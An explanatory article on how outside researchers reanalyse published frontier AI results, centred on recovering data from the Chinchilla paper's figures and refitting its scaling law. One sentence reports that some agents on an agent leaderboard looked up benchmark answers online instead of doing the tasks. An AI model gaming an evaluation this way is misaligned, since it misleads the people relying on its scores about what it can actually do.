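# Reanalysis of published frontier AI results by outside researchers

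## What outside reanalysis is and what it works with

Reanalysis is a new analysis of data, outputs or figures that someone else has published. In AI, it lets outsiders check claims about frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which only a handful of companies can afford to build. An academic usually cannot train such a model again, but can often redo the arithmetic in the developer's paper, refit a curve to the published points, or apply a different scoring rule to answers the model has already given.

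### Reanalysis, reproduction and replication

Scientists have several words for checking a result and use them inconsistently. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question, each using its own data. Under these definitions, someone who runs a team's script on the team's data and gets the published number has reproduced the result. Someone who trains and measures a new set of models is attempting a replication.

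Reanalysis falls between these. The analyst keeps the same data but changes something else, such as the fitting procedure, the scoring rule or which points to leave out. The nearest standard term is "robustness", which the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) reserves for the same question, the same data and "justifiable alternative analyses". The Center, a nonprofit that promotes open research, acknowledges that its own "reproducibility projects" were misnamed because they collected new data. AI papers also use these terms loosely. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) subtitled *Chinchilla Scaling* "A replication attempt", but it is a reanalysis in the sense used here, because they trained no models and worked from points they had recovered from someone else's graph.

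A reanalysis is also only one of the possible analyses of the data. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a crowd project published in Nature, measured how much results vary between analysts. For each of 100 studies, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the original data to test one claim. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.2. Conclusions matched more often, with 74% of the reanalyses reaching the original conclusion, 24% finding no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% finding the opposite. These figures come from social science, and an analyst probably has less freedom when fitting a curve to training results than when analysing a survey. Still, an outsider who gets a different number also has to explain the difference to show that the original was wrong.

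### Why outsiders rework old data

The main reason is money. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models in 2025, of which industry produced 87 and academia produced one. Developers released 80 of the 95 without training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models.

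Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that the cost of a frontier training run had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and projected runs of more than a billion dollars by 2027. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a figure that covers the whole company rather than any one model. By contrast, the April 2024 survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) found that a typical academic AI researcher could use four GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, for days at a time. Most respondents used their GPUs for work such as adapting existing models, running them or training small ones. Only 17% reported experiments in pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, and these were on models with under a billion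 parameters. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that 85% of academics surveyed in 2024 had no budget for cloud computing.

Even testing finished models can be expensive. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) assembled a shared repository of more than 200,000 evaluation results and estimated that repeating the runs behind them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not including expensive items such as long agent tasks. Refitting an equation to existing data takes only a laptop. The best-known refit estimated five unknown numbers from 240 data points.

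### The materials, from poorest to richest

What an outsider can ask depends on what the original team released. Roughly in order of richness:

- A headline number, such as a single benchmark score (a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks), lets an outsider ask whether it agrees with other published numbers for the same model.
- With a table, the outsider can ask whether the parts add up and whether the claimed trend runs through all the rows or only some.
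- A figure can yield the individual data points, and with them an answer to whether the published curve fits.
- A paper's source files, the typesetting files from which the authors produced the PDF, can reveal what values the authors had before they rounded them for print.
- Per-item results, the score of each model on each question, let the outsider ask how far an average depends on a few items, on their weighting or on the statistical model behind it.
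- Transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did during a test, help answer whether it earned its score in the way the test's designers intended.
- Checkpoints or weights, the saved parameters of a model during or after training, allow questions about inputs that nobody tried before. An outsider who uses them this way is collecting new data, and the work shades into replication.

Published scores, at the poor end of the list, are weaker evidence than they look. Batzner and colleagues cite two published scores, 63.7 and 48.8, for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Both were genuine, but the two evaluators had used different testing software, which nobody could have guessed from the numbers. In the repository as a whole, the platform that ran the model is unknown or missing for 98% of results. The temperature, which controls how random a model's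 answers are, appears in only 23% of rows when each of the 31 reporting formats counts equally.

Researchers can use transcripts to answer questions that they can't answer from scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) collected 21,730 runs of AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as browsers and code editors. The runs included over 2.5 billion tokens of model calls and showed, among other things, that some agents looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue that reading transcripts costs far less than running more evaluations. They note that the maintainers of prominent agent leaderboards, including SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to release logs alongside scores.

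The questions outsiders can ask depend on the material available to them. For *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) could query OpenAI's GPT-3 models and collect as many answers as they needed. For other model families they had neither access nor published outputs, so they could analyse only the published results. Data recovered by one team can also be reused by others. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 245 data points from a single graph, and two years later *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) and *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) both fitted new formulas to them.

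### Loss, compute and the scaling law

Many of the reanalyses concern scaling laws, formulas that predict a language model's loss from its size and its training data. Loss measures how well the model predicts text, and lower is better. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each about a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over a large body of text and report it in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. An average loss of 2 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was about 14%.

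Three quantities go with it. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets. D is the number of training tokens. C is the compute, the count of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, show how these connect. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations in all. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again, 4N. That makes 6N operations per token, and over D tokens

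C ≈ 6ND.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives a training compute of about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. This formula is approximate. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, while DeepMind reported 5.76 × 10²³. Papers also count parameters differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and word positions, while the Chinchilla team counted them.

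That team, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and proposed this formula for the final loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Scaling cannot remove it. A/N^α is the penalty for having a model of limited size, even a perfectly trained one. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited amount of data. The exponents α and β determine how fast each penalty shrinks. An analyst has to estimate E, A, B, α and β from the training runs.

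With the values Hoffmann and colleagues printed (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the formula predicts a loss of about 1.94 nats for Chinchilla. Of this, 0.083 comes from the model's limited size and 0.163 from its limited data. The rest is E, which stays fixed as size and data grow, so a larger budget can lower the predicted loss by at most about a quarter of a nat. Doubling N cuts the size term by about 21%, and doubling D cuts the data term by about 18%.

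With a fixed compute budget C, a model twice as large can be trained on only half as many tokens. The loss is lowest where a slight increase in N reduces it by exactly as much as the matching decrease in D raises it, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives a best model size that grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β), and a best number of tokens that grows as C^b, with b = α/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a and b are both 0.5, and model size and the number of tokens should grow in proportion.

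Small errors in the exponents matter because developers use such laws to plan runs far larger than the ones used to fit them. If an analyst's estimate of a is 0.05 too high, then after a thousandfold increase in compute, the recommended model is about 40% too large and the recommended number of tokens per parameter is half what it should be.

### Confidence intervals and the bootstrap

Any such estimate rests on a limited number of observations, and a different batch would have given a slightly different answer. A confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 50% to 70%. Over many repeated tests, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value. With 240 correct out of 400, the interval narrows to roughly 55% to 65%. Quadrupling the data halves the width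 because sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. Outsiders can therefore check a result before refitting anything, since an interval far too narrow for the number of training runs is suspicious.

The standard error of a success rate has a textbook formula, but for a five-number curve fit the usual tool is the bootstrap, which treats the data in hand as a stand-in for all the data one might have collected. Besiroglu and colleagues drew 240 points at random from their 240, putting each point back after drawing it, so some points came up more than once and others (a bit over a third, on average) not at all. They fitted the whole formula to that sample and repeated the process for a total of 4,000 fits. The standard error of each fitted number is the standard deviation of its 4,000 values. For the exponent a it was 0.018, which corresponds to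 an 80% interval about 0.05 wide.

Hoffmann and colleagues used a variant in which they took 100 samples, each containing 80% of the data, and reported the 10th and 90th percentiles of the results. Both methods capture only the uncertainty from which runs happened to be in the dataset. If an analyst misreads the axis of a graph or uses a formula of the wrong shape, the error affects all 4,000 refits and doesn't widen the interval.

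### Three ways a reanalysis can end

If the original calculation is wrong, the outsider gets a different answer from the same data and, ideally, finds the faulty step. These disputes can be resolved quickly because the original team can check its own code. Members of the Chinchilla team did so after Besiroglu and colleagues reported a mismatch, and confirmed that a fitting error had caused it. A claim can survive an error in the calculation behind it, but in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), a refit of another team's 29 training runs reversed the published advice.

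Outside researchers may also accept a paper's calculations but dispute its interpretation. Schaeffer and colleagues, for example, argued that apparently sudden jumps in ability came from the choice of metric. Rerunning code will not settle this kind of dispute, because the two sides disagree about which measurement to use.

Finally, the claim may hold up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how the Chinchilla method and results respond to various perturbations and concluded that the guidance holds. The value of such a result depends on how easily the claim could have failed the test, and on the data, since a reanalyst inherits any faults in the original team's models, training text and measurements. The Center for Open Science says of checks in general that a successful reproduction does not by itself imply that a replication with new data would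 succeed.

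## Recovering data from published figures and source files

A figure is often the only place where a developer releases the results of individual training runs. Digitisation turns the figure back into a table. The analyst measures each mark's position on the page, and sometimes its colour, and converts those measurements into the values they represent. How well this works depends mostly on the file format. A bitmap, such as a PNG or JPEG, stores only the colour of each pixel. A vector graphic, which plotting software can write straight into a PDF, stores instructions for drawing each shape in a given colour at a given position, so the file still contains the coordinates of every point, often to more decimal places than the analysis needs.

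### From coloured circles to training runs

The Chinchilla study includes a scatter plot in vector form in which each circle is one training run. The horizontal position gives the training compute and the vertical position gives the number of parameters, both on logarithmic scales. The colour gives the final loss. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the runs in four steps:

1. They downloaded the PDF and saved it as SVG, a text format for vector graphics that a short program can search.
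2. For each circle in the file, they read the two coordinates and the fill colour.
3. They converted coordinates into compute and model size using the labels and ticks on the axes. On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, so two marks of known value fix the whole scale.
4. They went down the plot's colour bar pixel by pixel. The bar covers losses from 2.00 to 5.00 on a logarithmic scale, so the height of a pixel gives the loss that its colour stands for. They then looked up each circle's colour.

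The plot doesn't show the number of training tokens, but it follows from the other two quantities through C ≈ 6ND.

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues had trained more than 400. To test their fit against the original one, they had to assume that the recovered runs were a generic or random subset of all the runs. The circles in the figure also don't show what happened during training. Some large models trained on very little data had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues could not tell why. They left five such runs out of their main fit, leaving 240. Someone with the training logs might have been able to check whether those runs had gone wrong.

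Reading loss from colour limits its precision. The palette's 256 colours divide the range from 2 to 5 into logarithmic steps of about 0.36%, or 0.007 at a loss of 2 and 0.018 at a loss of 5. Besiroglu and colleagues put the accuracy at roughly 0.01. This would be a serious limitation for comparing two individual runs, since by the published formula, doubling Chinchilla's parameters while keeping its data fixed would lower its loss by only about 0.017. It matters less for a curve fit, because rounding to the nearest colour raises some losses and lowers others, and most of the error cancels over 240 points. A misread axis is more dangerous because it distorts all the points in the same pattern.

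### A 10% disagreement over one dashed line

The model-size axis has no tick marks, so Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that the vertical centre of each printed label lined up with its value. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024), a post on the blog Shape of Code, tested this assumption by taking the coordinates directly from the PDF's drawing instructions instead of converting the PDF to SVG first. The compute values agreed with the earlier extraction to five decimal places, but the model sizes differed by about 10%. Besiroglu and colleagues had released their extraction code with the reconstructed dataset, so the blogger could trace the difference to the constants in the code.

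The dispute depended on a horizontal dashed line labeled "40B". In the SVG file, where vertical coordinates increase down the page, the 100B mark is at 26.872 and the dashed line is at 66.113, which is 39.241 units lower. If the line stands for exactly 40 billion parameters, that distance is log₁₀(100/40) = 0.3979 of the distance for a factor of ten. A full factor of ten is then 39.241/0.3979 = 98.61 units, which puts 10B at 125.48. The code put it at 124.29, and the blogger concluded that the code was wrong.

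However, the 40B label is probably rounded, because it marks a projected result rather than an axis tick. Hoffmann and colleagues explain in the caption that 40 billion parameters is the best model size they project for the compute budget of Gopher, the earlier DeepMind model. If the line's real value is 39.554 billion, the same 39.241 units cover 0.4028 of a factor of ten, and 10B lands at 124.29, exactly the position in the code.

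| | If the line marks 40B | If the line marks 39.554B |
|---|---|---|
| Units per factor of ten | 98.61 | 97.42 |
| Position of 10B | 125.48 | 124.29 |
| Position of 1B | 224.09 | 221.71 |
| Position of 100M | 322.70 | 319.13 |

The two values for the line differ by only 1.1%, but the error grows with distance from the top mark. The blogger used two marks 0.4 orders of magnitude apart to set the scale for models up to 3.4 orders of magnitude below the top one. A circle that the original calibration reads as a 10-billion-parameter model comes out 2.8% larger under the 40B assumption. The difference is 5.7% at 1 billion parameters, 8.7% at 100 million, and nearly 10% at 44 million, the smallest model that Hoffmann and colleagues list. The token counts come out smaller, since a larger N at the same compute means a smaller D.

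The blogger contacted the refit's authors, and Besiroglu replied within days that the line was at about 39.5B or 39.6B, judging by Gopher's published budget, though with some uncertainty. The blogger then looked at the neighbouring panel of the same figure, which has model size on its horizontal axis and lines at what appear to be the axis values. The smallest and largest models read from that panel closely matched the sizes in the original paper, and the "40B" line came out at 39.554B. The blogger accepts this value and thanks the authors, but the Shape of Code post still opens by announcing errors in their extraction and still prints "corrected" constants and parameters. Those corrections all depend on the line being at 40B, so the original calibration stands if the blogger's later value is used. The axis labels provide a simpler check. In the original code, the positions of 100B, 10B,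 1B and 100M are evenly spaced, 97.42 units apart, as they should be on a logarithmic axis. If the "corrected" scale were right, the printed 100M label would be more than three units out of place.

Even if the blogger had been right, the results would have changed little. With the altered sizes, E fell from 1.82 to 1.80 in the bootstrap version of the fit, a change smaller than its standard error of 0.03, and β stayed at 0.37. The constant A fell from 482 to 370 in that version but rose from 514 to 548.5 in a single direct fit, which suggests that the noise in estimating A is much larger than any effect of the calibration.

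A more general test supports the same conclusion. Misreading the scale of a logarithmic axis is equivalent to raising every model size to some power s, apart from a constant factor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* applies distortions of this form and shows that the fitted α changes in proportion to 1/s. Here s would be about 0.988, which shifts α by about 0.004, a fifth of its standard error. The original study's own model sizes are less certain than that. The parameter counts Hoffmann and colleagues list differ from those a standard formula gives for the same architectures by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. Refitting with either set still gives a recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

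### Numbers left in the source files

Researchers typically write machine-learning papers in TeX, a typesetting language, and the preprint server arXiv offers the TeX files for download alongside the PDF. TeX ignores whatever follows a percent sign on a line, so authors use the sign to leave notes or to remove old text from the PDF without deleting it. Anyone who downloads the source can read both.

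Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise values of the Chinchilla parameters in such comments. The paper's text gives α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, while the comments give 0.3392 and 0.2849. The difference of 0.0049 in β matters because β is an exponent on a very large number. For a typical training set of 10¹¹ tokens, using 0.28 multiplies the data term by (10¹¹)^0.0049, which makes it about 13% too large. This raises the predicted loss by about 0.04, several times the error from reading colours. The rounding explained most, but not all, of the misfit that Besiroglu and colleagues had first noticed.

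A comment is weaker evidence than a printed number, because the authors never vouched for it and it may date from an earlier draft. In this case there is a way to check. Hoffmann and colleagues give the best model size for a compute budget C as

N_opt = G(C/6)^a, with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) and a = β/(α+β).

For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the values in the comments give about 40 billion parameters, matching the figure's caption, while the rounded values printed in the paper give about 32 billion. The comments therefore almost certainly hold the fit the team used, and a reader who relied on the printed values could not have reproduced the projection in the caption.

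### Checking an extraction against a published number

Researchers can check digitised points in the same way, by running the original team's analysis on them and seeing whether they get the original result. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, using a chart of IsoFLOP curves from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each curve plots loss for models of different sizes trained with the same compute budget, and the budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. Meta's team fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point as the best number of training tokens for that budget, and fitted a power law through those lowest points to plan a 405-billion-parameter model. Czech and colleagues extracted the points by the SVG method that Besiroglu and colleagues had used, repeated the parabola fits, and got an exponent of 0.5368, against a published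 0.537. Having reproduced the published result, they argued that the parabola method itself gave a wrong estimate of the best split between model size and data.

The text of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* rounds the scaling law's exponent to 0.53 and its coefficient to 0.29. At 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, these values give an optimal number of training tokens of only about 10.5 trillion, but the paper reports 16.55 trillion. An exponent of 0.537 gives 15.8 trillion, about 5% short of Meta's figure, and rounding in the exponent and coefficient together is just large enough to explain the remaining gap. The more precise exponent that Czech and colleagues matched is therefore the one consistent with Meta's figure.

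The exponent can match to three decimals even if the recovered data contain errors. It is the slope of a line on logarithmic axes, so reading every token count 10% too high would move the line up without changing its slope, and the exponent would still be 0.537. Reading every loss 0.05 too high wouldn't change the exponent either, since a parabola shifted upwards has its lowest point at the same number of tokens. That error in the losses would matter a great deal when estimating E, the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. A fuller check would also reproduce at least one published loss and the recommended number of tokens, which depends on the height of the line.

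The researchers who refit the Chinchilla scaling law have reported that repeating the original team's fitting mistake on their reconstructed data reproduces the published law. They still don't know whether the reconstructed points match the originals exactly, but points with serious errors would be unlikely to reproduce a flawed result so closely.

### Where digitisation fails

With a bitmap, the analyst has to find the centre of each marker by eye or with image software. Dr. Drang (2026), in *Pulling values from a graph without an LLM*, describes doing this for a chart with 29 points, unrelated to AI. The blogger measured 512.6 units of screen distance between the labels for −4 and 4, or about 64 per unit on the axis, then laid a diamond over each marker by hand and used a script to convert the diamonds' positions into values. The job took about half an hour. ChatGPT had already failed to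 read the same chart after several attempts. Claude had added a date that wasn't there and put the last seven values on the wrong dates, and even after the blogger repaired this, its readings were off by up to 0.2. Newer models may well do better than those of February 2026. Dr. Drang was bothered that the errors had no consistent size or direction, whereas a mistake in a script usually shifts all the values in a way a person can recognise and undo.

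Overlapping points are a problem mainly in bitmaps, where a marker completely covered by another is lost. A vector file normally still contains a separate drawing instruction for the hidden marker. But some authors embed crowded scatter plots in the PDF as bitmaps, because thousands of separate shapes make a page slow to display. Vector files can also be awkward to work with. Shape of Code found that programs for converting PDF to SVG often rearrange a file's internal structure without changing its appearance, and judged that Besiroglu and colleagues had been lucky to get a version that was easy to process.

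Nothing in the file can make up for missing axis values. On a linear axis without numbers, an analyst can still tell that one gap between points is twice another, but on a logarithmic axis even these ratios are lost, because the distance that represents a factor of ten is unknown.

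## Refitting the Chinchilla scaling law

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered data on 245 training runs from a figure in the Chinchilla paper. They used it to redo one of the paper's three estimates of the best model size, the one that disagreed with the other two. The new estimate agreed with both, and the Chinchilla team then confirmed that a mistake in its own fitting had caused the disagreement.

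### Three estimates of the same optimum

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods, which they called Approaches 1, 2 and 3, to estimate how best to divide a training compute budget C between parameters and tokens. Each gives a value for the exponent a, where the best model size grows as C^a.

For Approach 1, the team trained models of 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of time, the longest 16 times the shortest. They smoothed the training loss curves and found the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. Fitting a power law to these models gave a = 0.50.

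Approach 2 uses IsoFLOP curves. The team chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each. They fitted a parabola to the final losses for each budget and took the model size at its lowest point as the best. This gave a = 0.49.

Approach 3 fits the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses of all these runs at once and calculates the optimum from the fitted constants. It gave a = 0.46.

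This small gap compounds with scale. Dividing the token counts that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend by the model sizes gives these tokens per parameter:

| Model size | Approach 1 | Approach 2 | Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |
| 10 trillion | 22 | 29 | 143 |

Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that Approach 3 favoured smaller models and offered an explanation. In their data, the best model size seemed to grow slightly more slowly at high compute than a pure power law predicts. Their fitting method also gave less weight to the low-compute runs, which the formula fitted badly. Approach 3 would then have captured a real slowdown that the other approaches averaged away. This was a reasonable guess, and if it had been right, the smaller models would have been the better choice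 for large compute budgets.

The Chinchilla team put the best size for Gopher's compute budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters and trained Chinchilla at the top of that range, citing dataset size and computational efficiency. So the outlying estimate, which favored a smaller model, had little influence on the model's size. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher, which has four times as many parameters.

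### Repeating the fit

Besiroglu and colleagues followed the procedure in the original appendix. The aim is to find the five constants that minimise

Σ Huber( log L̂(N, D) − log L ),

where L̂ is the loss the formula predicts, L is the observed loss, and the sum runs over all training runs. A difference between two logarithms is roughly a percentage error, so a run with a high loss counts no more than one with a low loss. The Huber function turns each miss r into a penalty. If |r| is below a threshold δ, the penalty is r²/2, and above the threshold it is δ(|r| − δ/2). Large misses therefore count in proportion to their size instead of its square, which stops a few strange runs from dragging the whole curve towards them. Both teams set δ to 0.001, so any miss of more than about 0.1% counts as large.

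Both teams used L-BFGS to find the constants because no formula gives the best values directly. The algorithm starts from a guess, reduces the fitting error step by step, and stops when further steps hardly help. Because it can stop at a local minimum, both teams ran it from 4,500 starting points and kept the best result. The starting points formed a grid with five values each for α, β and log E, and six each for log A and log B.

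Besiroglu and colleagues dropped the five unusual runs, which all had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and used the remaining 240 for the main fit. They skipped the grid of starting points for the 4,000 bootstrap refits because they had found that a closely related algorithm, BFGS, came very close to the minimum without it.

The original law, with the unrounded constants from the paper's source files, is

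L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849.

The refit is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

| Constant | Refit | Standard error | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 482.01 | 124.58 | 406.4 |
| B | 2085.43 | 1293.23 | 410.7 |
| E | 1.8172 | 0.03 | 1.6934 |
| α | 0.3478 | 0.02 | 0.3392 |
| β | 0.3658 | 0.02 | 0.2849 |
| a = β/(α + β) | 0.5126 | 0.02 | 0.454 |

The last entry in the original column is the value Besiroglu and colleagues report, but the exponents above it give 0.456. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

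The constants for model size barely changed, with α moving by less than half a standard error. E and β each moved by about four standard errors. B is five times as large as before, but its standard error is more than half its value, so the data barely constrain it. A slightly higher β can offset a much higher B.

The two laws predict similar losses for models like those in the study. For a model with a billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the original law gives a loss of 2.355, made up of 1.693 for E, 0.360 for limited model size and 0.302 for limited data. The refit gives 2.372, made up of 1.817, 0.357 and 0.197. The totals differ by less than 1%, but the part due to limited data is a third smaller in the refit. Adding data can therefore reduce the loss by less, and the best split of a large budget shifts towards bigger models.

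Besiroglu and colleagues also tested whether the differences could be due to chance. If the original constants were the best fit to the full dataset, and the 240 runs were a random sample of it, the refitted constants should differ from the original ones only by sampling error, which the bootstrap can estimate. The actual difference was far larger, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁸. The exact p-value is unreliable because the test's approximations are inaccurate for such extreme results. However, the test does rule out chance in the selection of runs shown in the figure as the explanation, provided the sample was close to random.

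### Signs that the original fit had gone wrong

The problem was most visible in the residuals, the differences between predicted and observed losses. With the constants printed in the paper, the residuals were not centred on zero. The refit's predictions were closer to the observed loss for 90% of the runs. A refit will always do somewhat better on the data it was fitted to, but the gap here was much too large for that to explain it.

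Another sign of the problem was visible in the paper without any refitting. Hoffmann and colleagues gave these 80% intervals for the exponent a: 0.488 to 0.502 with Approach 1, 0.462 to 0.534 with Approach 2, and 0.454 to 0.455 with Approach 3. The Approach 3 interval is 72 times narrower than the Approach 2 interval, although both methods used the same few hundred models.

Besiroglu and colleagues estimated how many runs it would take to get an interval as narrow as the original one, which was printed as 0.454 to 0.455. Their own interval, from 240 runs, was about 0.05 wide, or 50 times wider. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, matching the original would take 50², or 2,500, times as many runs, which comes to 600,000. The Chinchilla team had trained a little over 400 models. The estimate is rough because both widths are rounded. The wider interval is closer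 to 0.046, which lowers the estimate to about 510,000 runs. The original interval could be almost 0.002 wide, which would still require more than 120,000.

The original law also contradicted the study's own recommendation. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the law implies an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with Approaches 1 and 2. The ratio implied by the law rises with the compute budget and, using the unrounded constants, reaches 70 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times Gopher's budget.

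These symptoms could also have arisen without an error in the fit, if the formula had the wrong shape, as the original team's remark about a bend suggested, or if the digitised points were faulty. But fitting the same formula to the same reconstructed points gave a = 0.51, with an interval that overlapped those of Approaches 1 and 2, so the bend was not needed to explain the disagreement.

### Rounding and an optimiser that stopped early

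When Besiroglu and colleagues announced their results in April 2024, they could list problems with the original Chinchilla fit but could not yet explain them. They gave two causes in a revised paper a month later.

Part of the misfit came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the Chinchilla paper's text. Besiroglu and colleagues compared log-likelihoods, which measure how probable the data are under each set of constants. The log-likelihood is 562 for the printed constants, 838 for the unrounded ones and 880 for the refit, where higher is better. Rounding alone therefore accounts for 87% of the gap between the printed constants and the refit, and so for most of the apparent misfit in the April version, which had copied the printed constants correctly.

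The remaining 42 points mean that the data are e⁴², or more than 10¹⁸, times as probable under the refit as under the unrounded original, and a likelihood-ratio test gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶. This difference came from the optimiser. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla study, explained on Twitter that the team's code had averaged the Huber penalties over the runs when it should have summed them.

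Averaging the penalties over 400 runs instead of summing them can make an optimiser stop too early, even though it doesn't move the function's lowest point. An optimiser stops when the slope, or the improvement from one step to the next, falls below a fixed threshold, and averaging makes both 400 times smaller. The optimiser can therefore stop where the slope of the sum is still almost 400 times the threshold. The penalties were already tiny before averaging, since with δ at 0.001, a run that the formula misses by 1% adds less than 0.00001 to the sum.

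The same mistake explains the narrow interval. In each bootstrap refit, the optimiser stopped close to its starting point, so the refits gave nearly the same answer whichever runs were in the sample.

The published constants may show a trace of this. A and B are almost equal in the original law, at 406.4 and 410.7, though the theory doesn't require them to be. Their natural logarithms are 6.01 and 6.02, and the grid of starting points included 5 for both. The logarithms may have started at 5 and moved by about one before the algorithm stopped prematurely, but the similarity could also be a coincidence.

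Outside researchers supplied most of the case against the published fit. They found the misfit, the impossible interval and the conflict with the 20-to-1 ratio, recovered the unrounded constants, and showed that other constants better fit the data points they had. They could not show why the original team had missed those constants. The paper gives the objective as a sum both times it appears, so readers could not have known that the team had averaged instead. Until Borgeaud explained this, the 160 or more runs that the outsiders lacked might have justified the original constants.

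The original team could settle the matter because they still had the code and were willing to look. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling-law research, lists the equation, the training setup and the optimisation method among the choices that can change a study's conclusions. Czech and colleagues cite a survey of over 50 scaling-law papers, more than half of which did not fully describe their fitting procedure. A full description would not have helped here, because the written procedure was correct and the code departed from it.

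### The two laws at Gopher's budget

The practical difference between the laws shows up when they have to divide the same budget. For Gopher's 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the formula C = 6ND means that parameters times tokens must equal 9.6 × 10²². The best model size is

N = G × (9.6 × 10²²)^a, with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

For the original law, αA is 137.9 and βB is 117.0. Their ratio, 1.178, raised to the power 1/0.6241 gives G = 1.300. The exponent a is 0.2849/0.6241 = 0.4565, and (9.6 × 10²²)^0.4565 is about 3.10 × 10¹⁰. Multiplying by G gives 40 billion parameters.

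For the refit, αA is 167.6 and βB is 762.9, a ratio of 0.2198. Raising that ratio to the power 1/0.7136 gives G = 0.1196. The exponent is 0.3658/0.7136 = 0.5126, and (9.6 × 10²²)^0.5126 is about 6.04 × 10¹¹. Multiplying by G gives 72 billion parameters.

| | Original law | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| G | 1.300 | 0.1196 |
| a | 0.4565 | 0.5126 |
| Best model size | 40.3 billion | 72.2 billion |
| Best number of tokens | 2.38 trillion | 1.33 trillion |
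| Tokens per parameter | 59 | 18 |

Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens (20 tokens per parameter), is almost exactly at the refit's optimum. The rounded constants in the Chinchilla paper's text imply 93 tokens per parameter, which is further from that optimum than the original team's own fit.

Choosing the wrong model size raises the loss only slightly. By the refit's formula, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on 2.38 trillion tokens would reach a loss of 1.978, compared with 1.974 if the same compute were split optimally between parameters and tokens. An optimal split could have reached 1.978 with about 11% less compute. The waste grows with scale. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the optimal size is 424 billion parameters under the original law but about a trillion under the refit, and following the original law would waste nearly a quarter of the compute.

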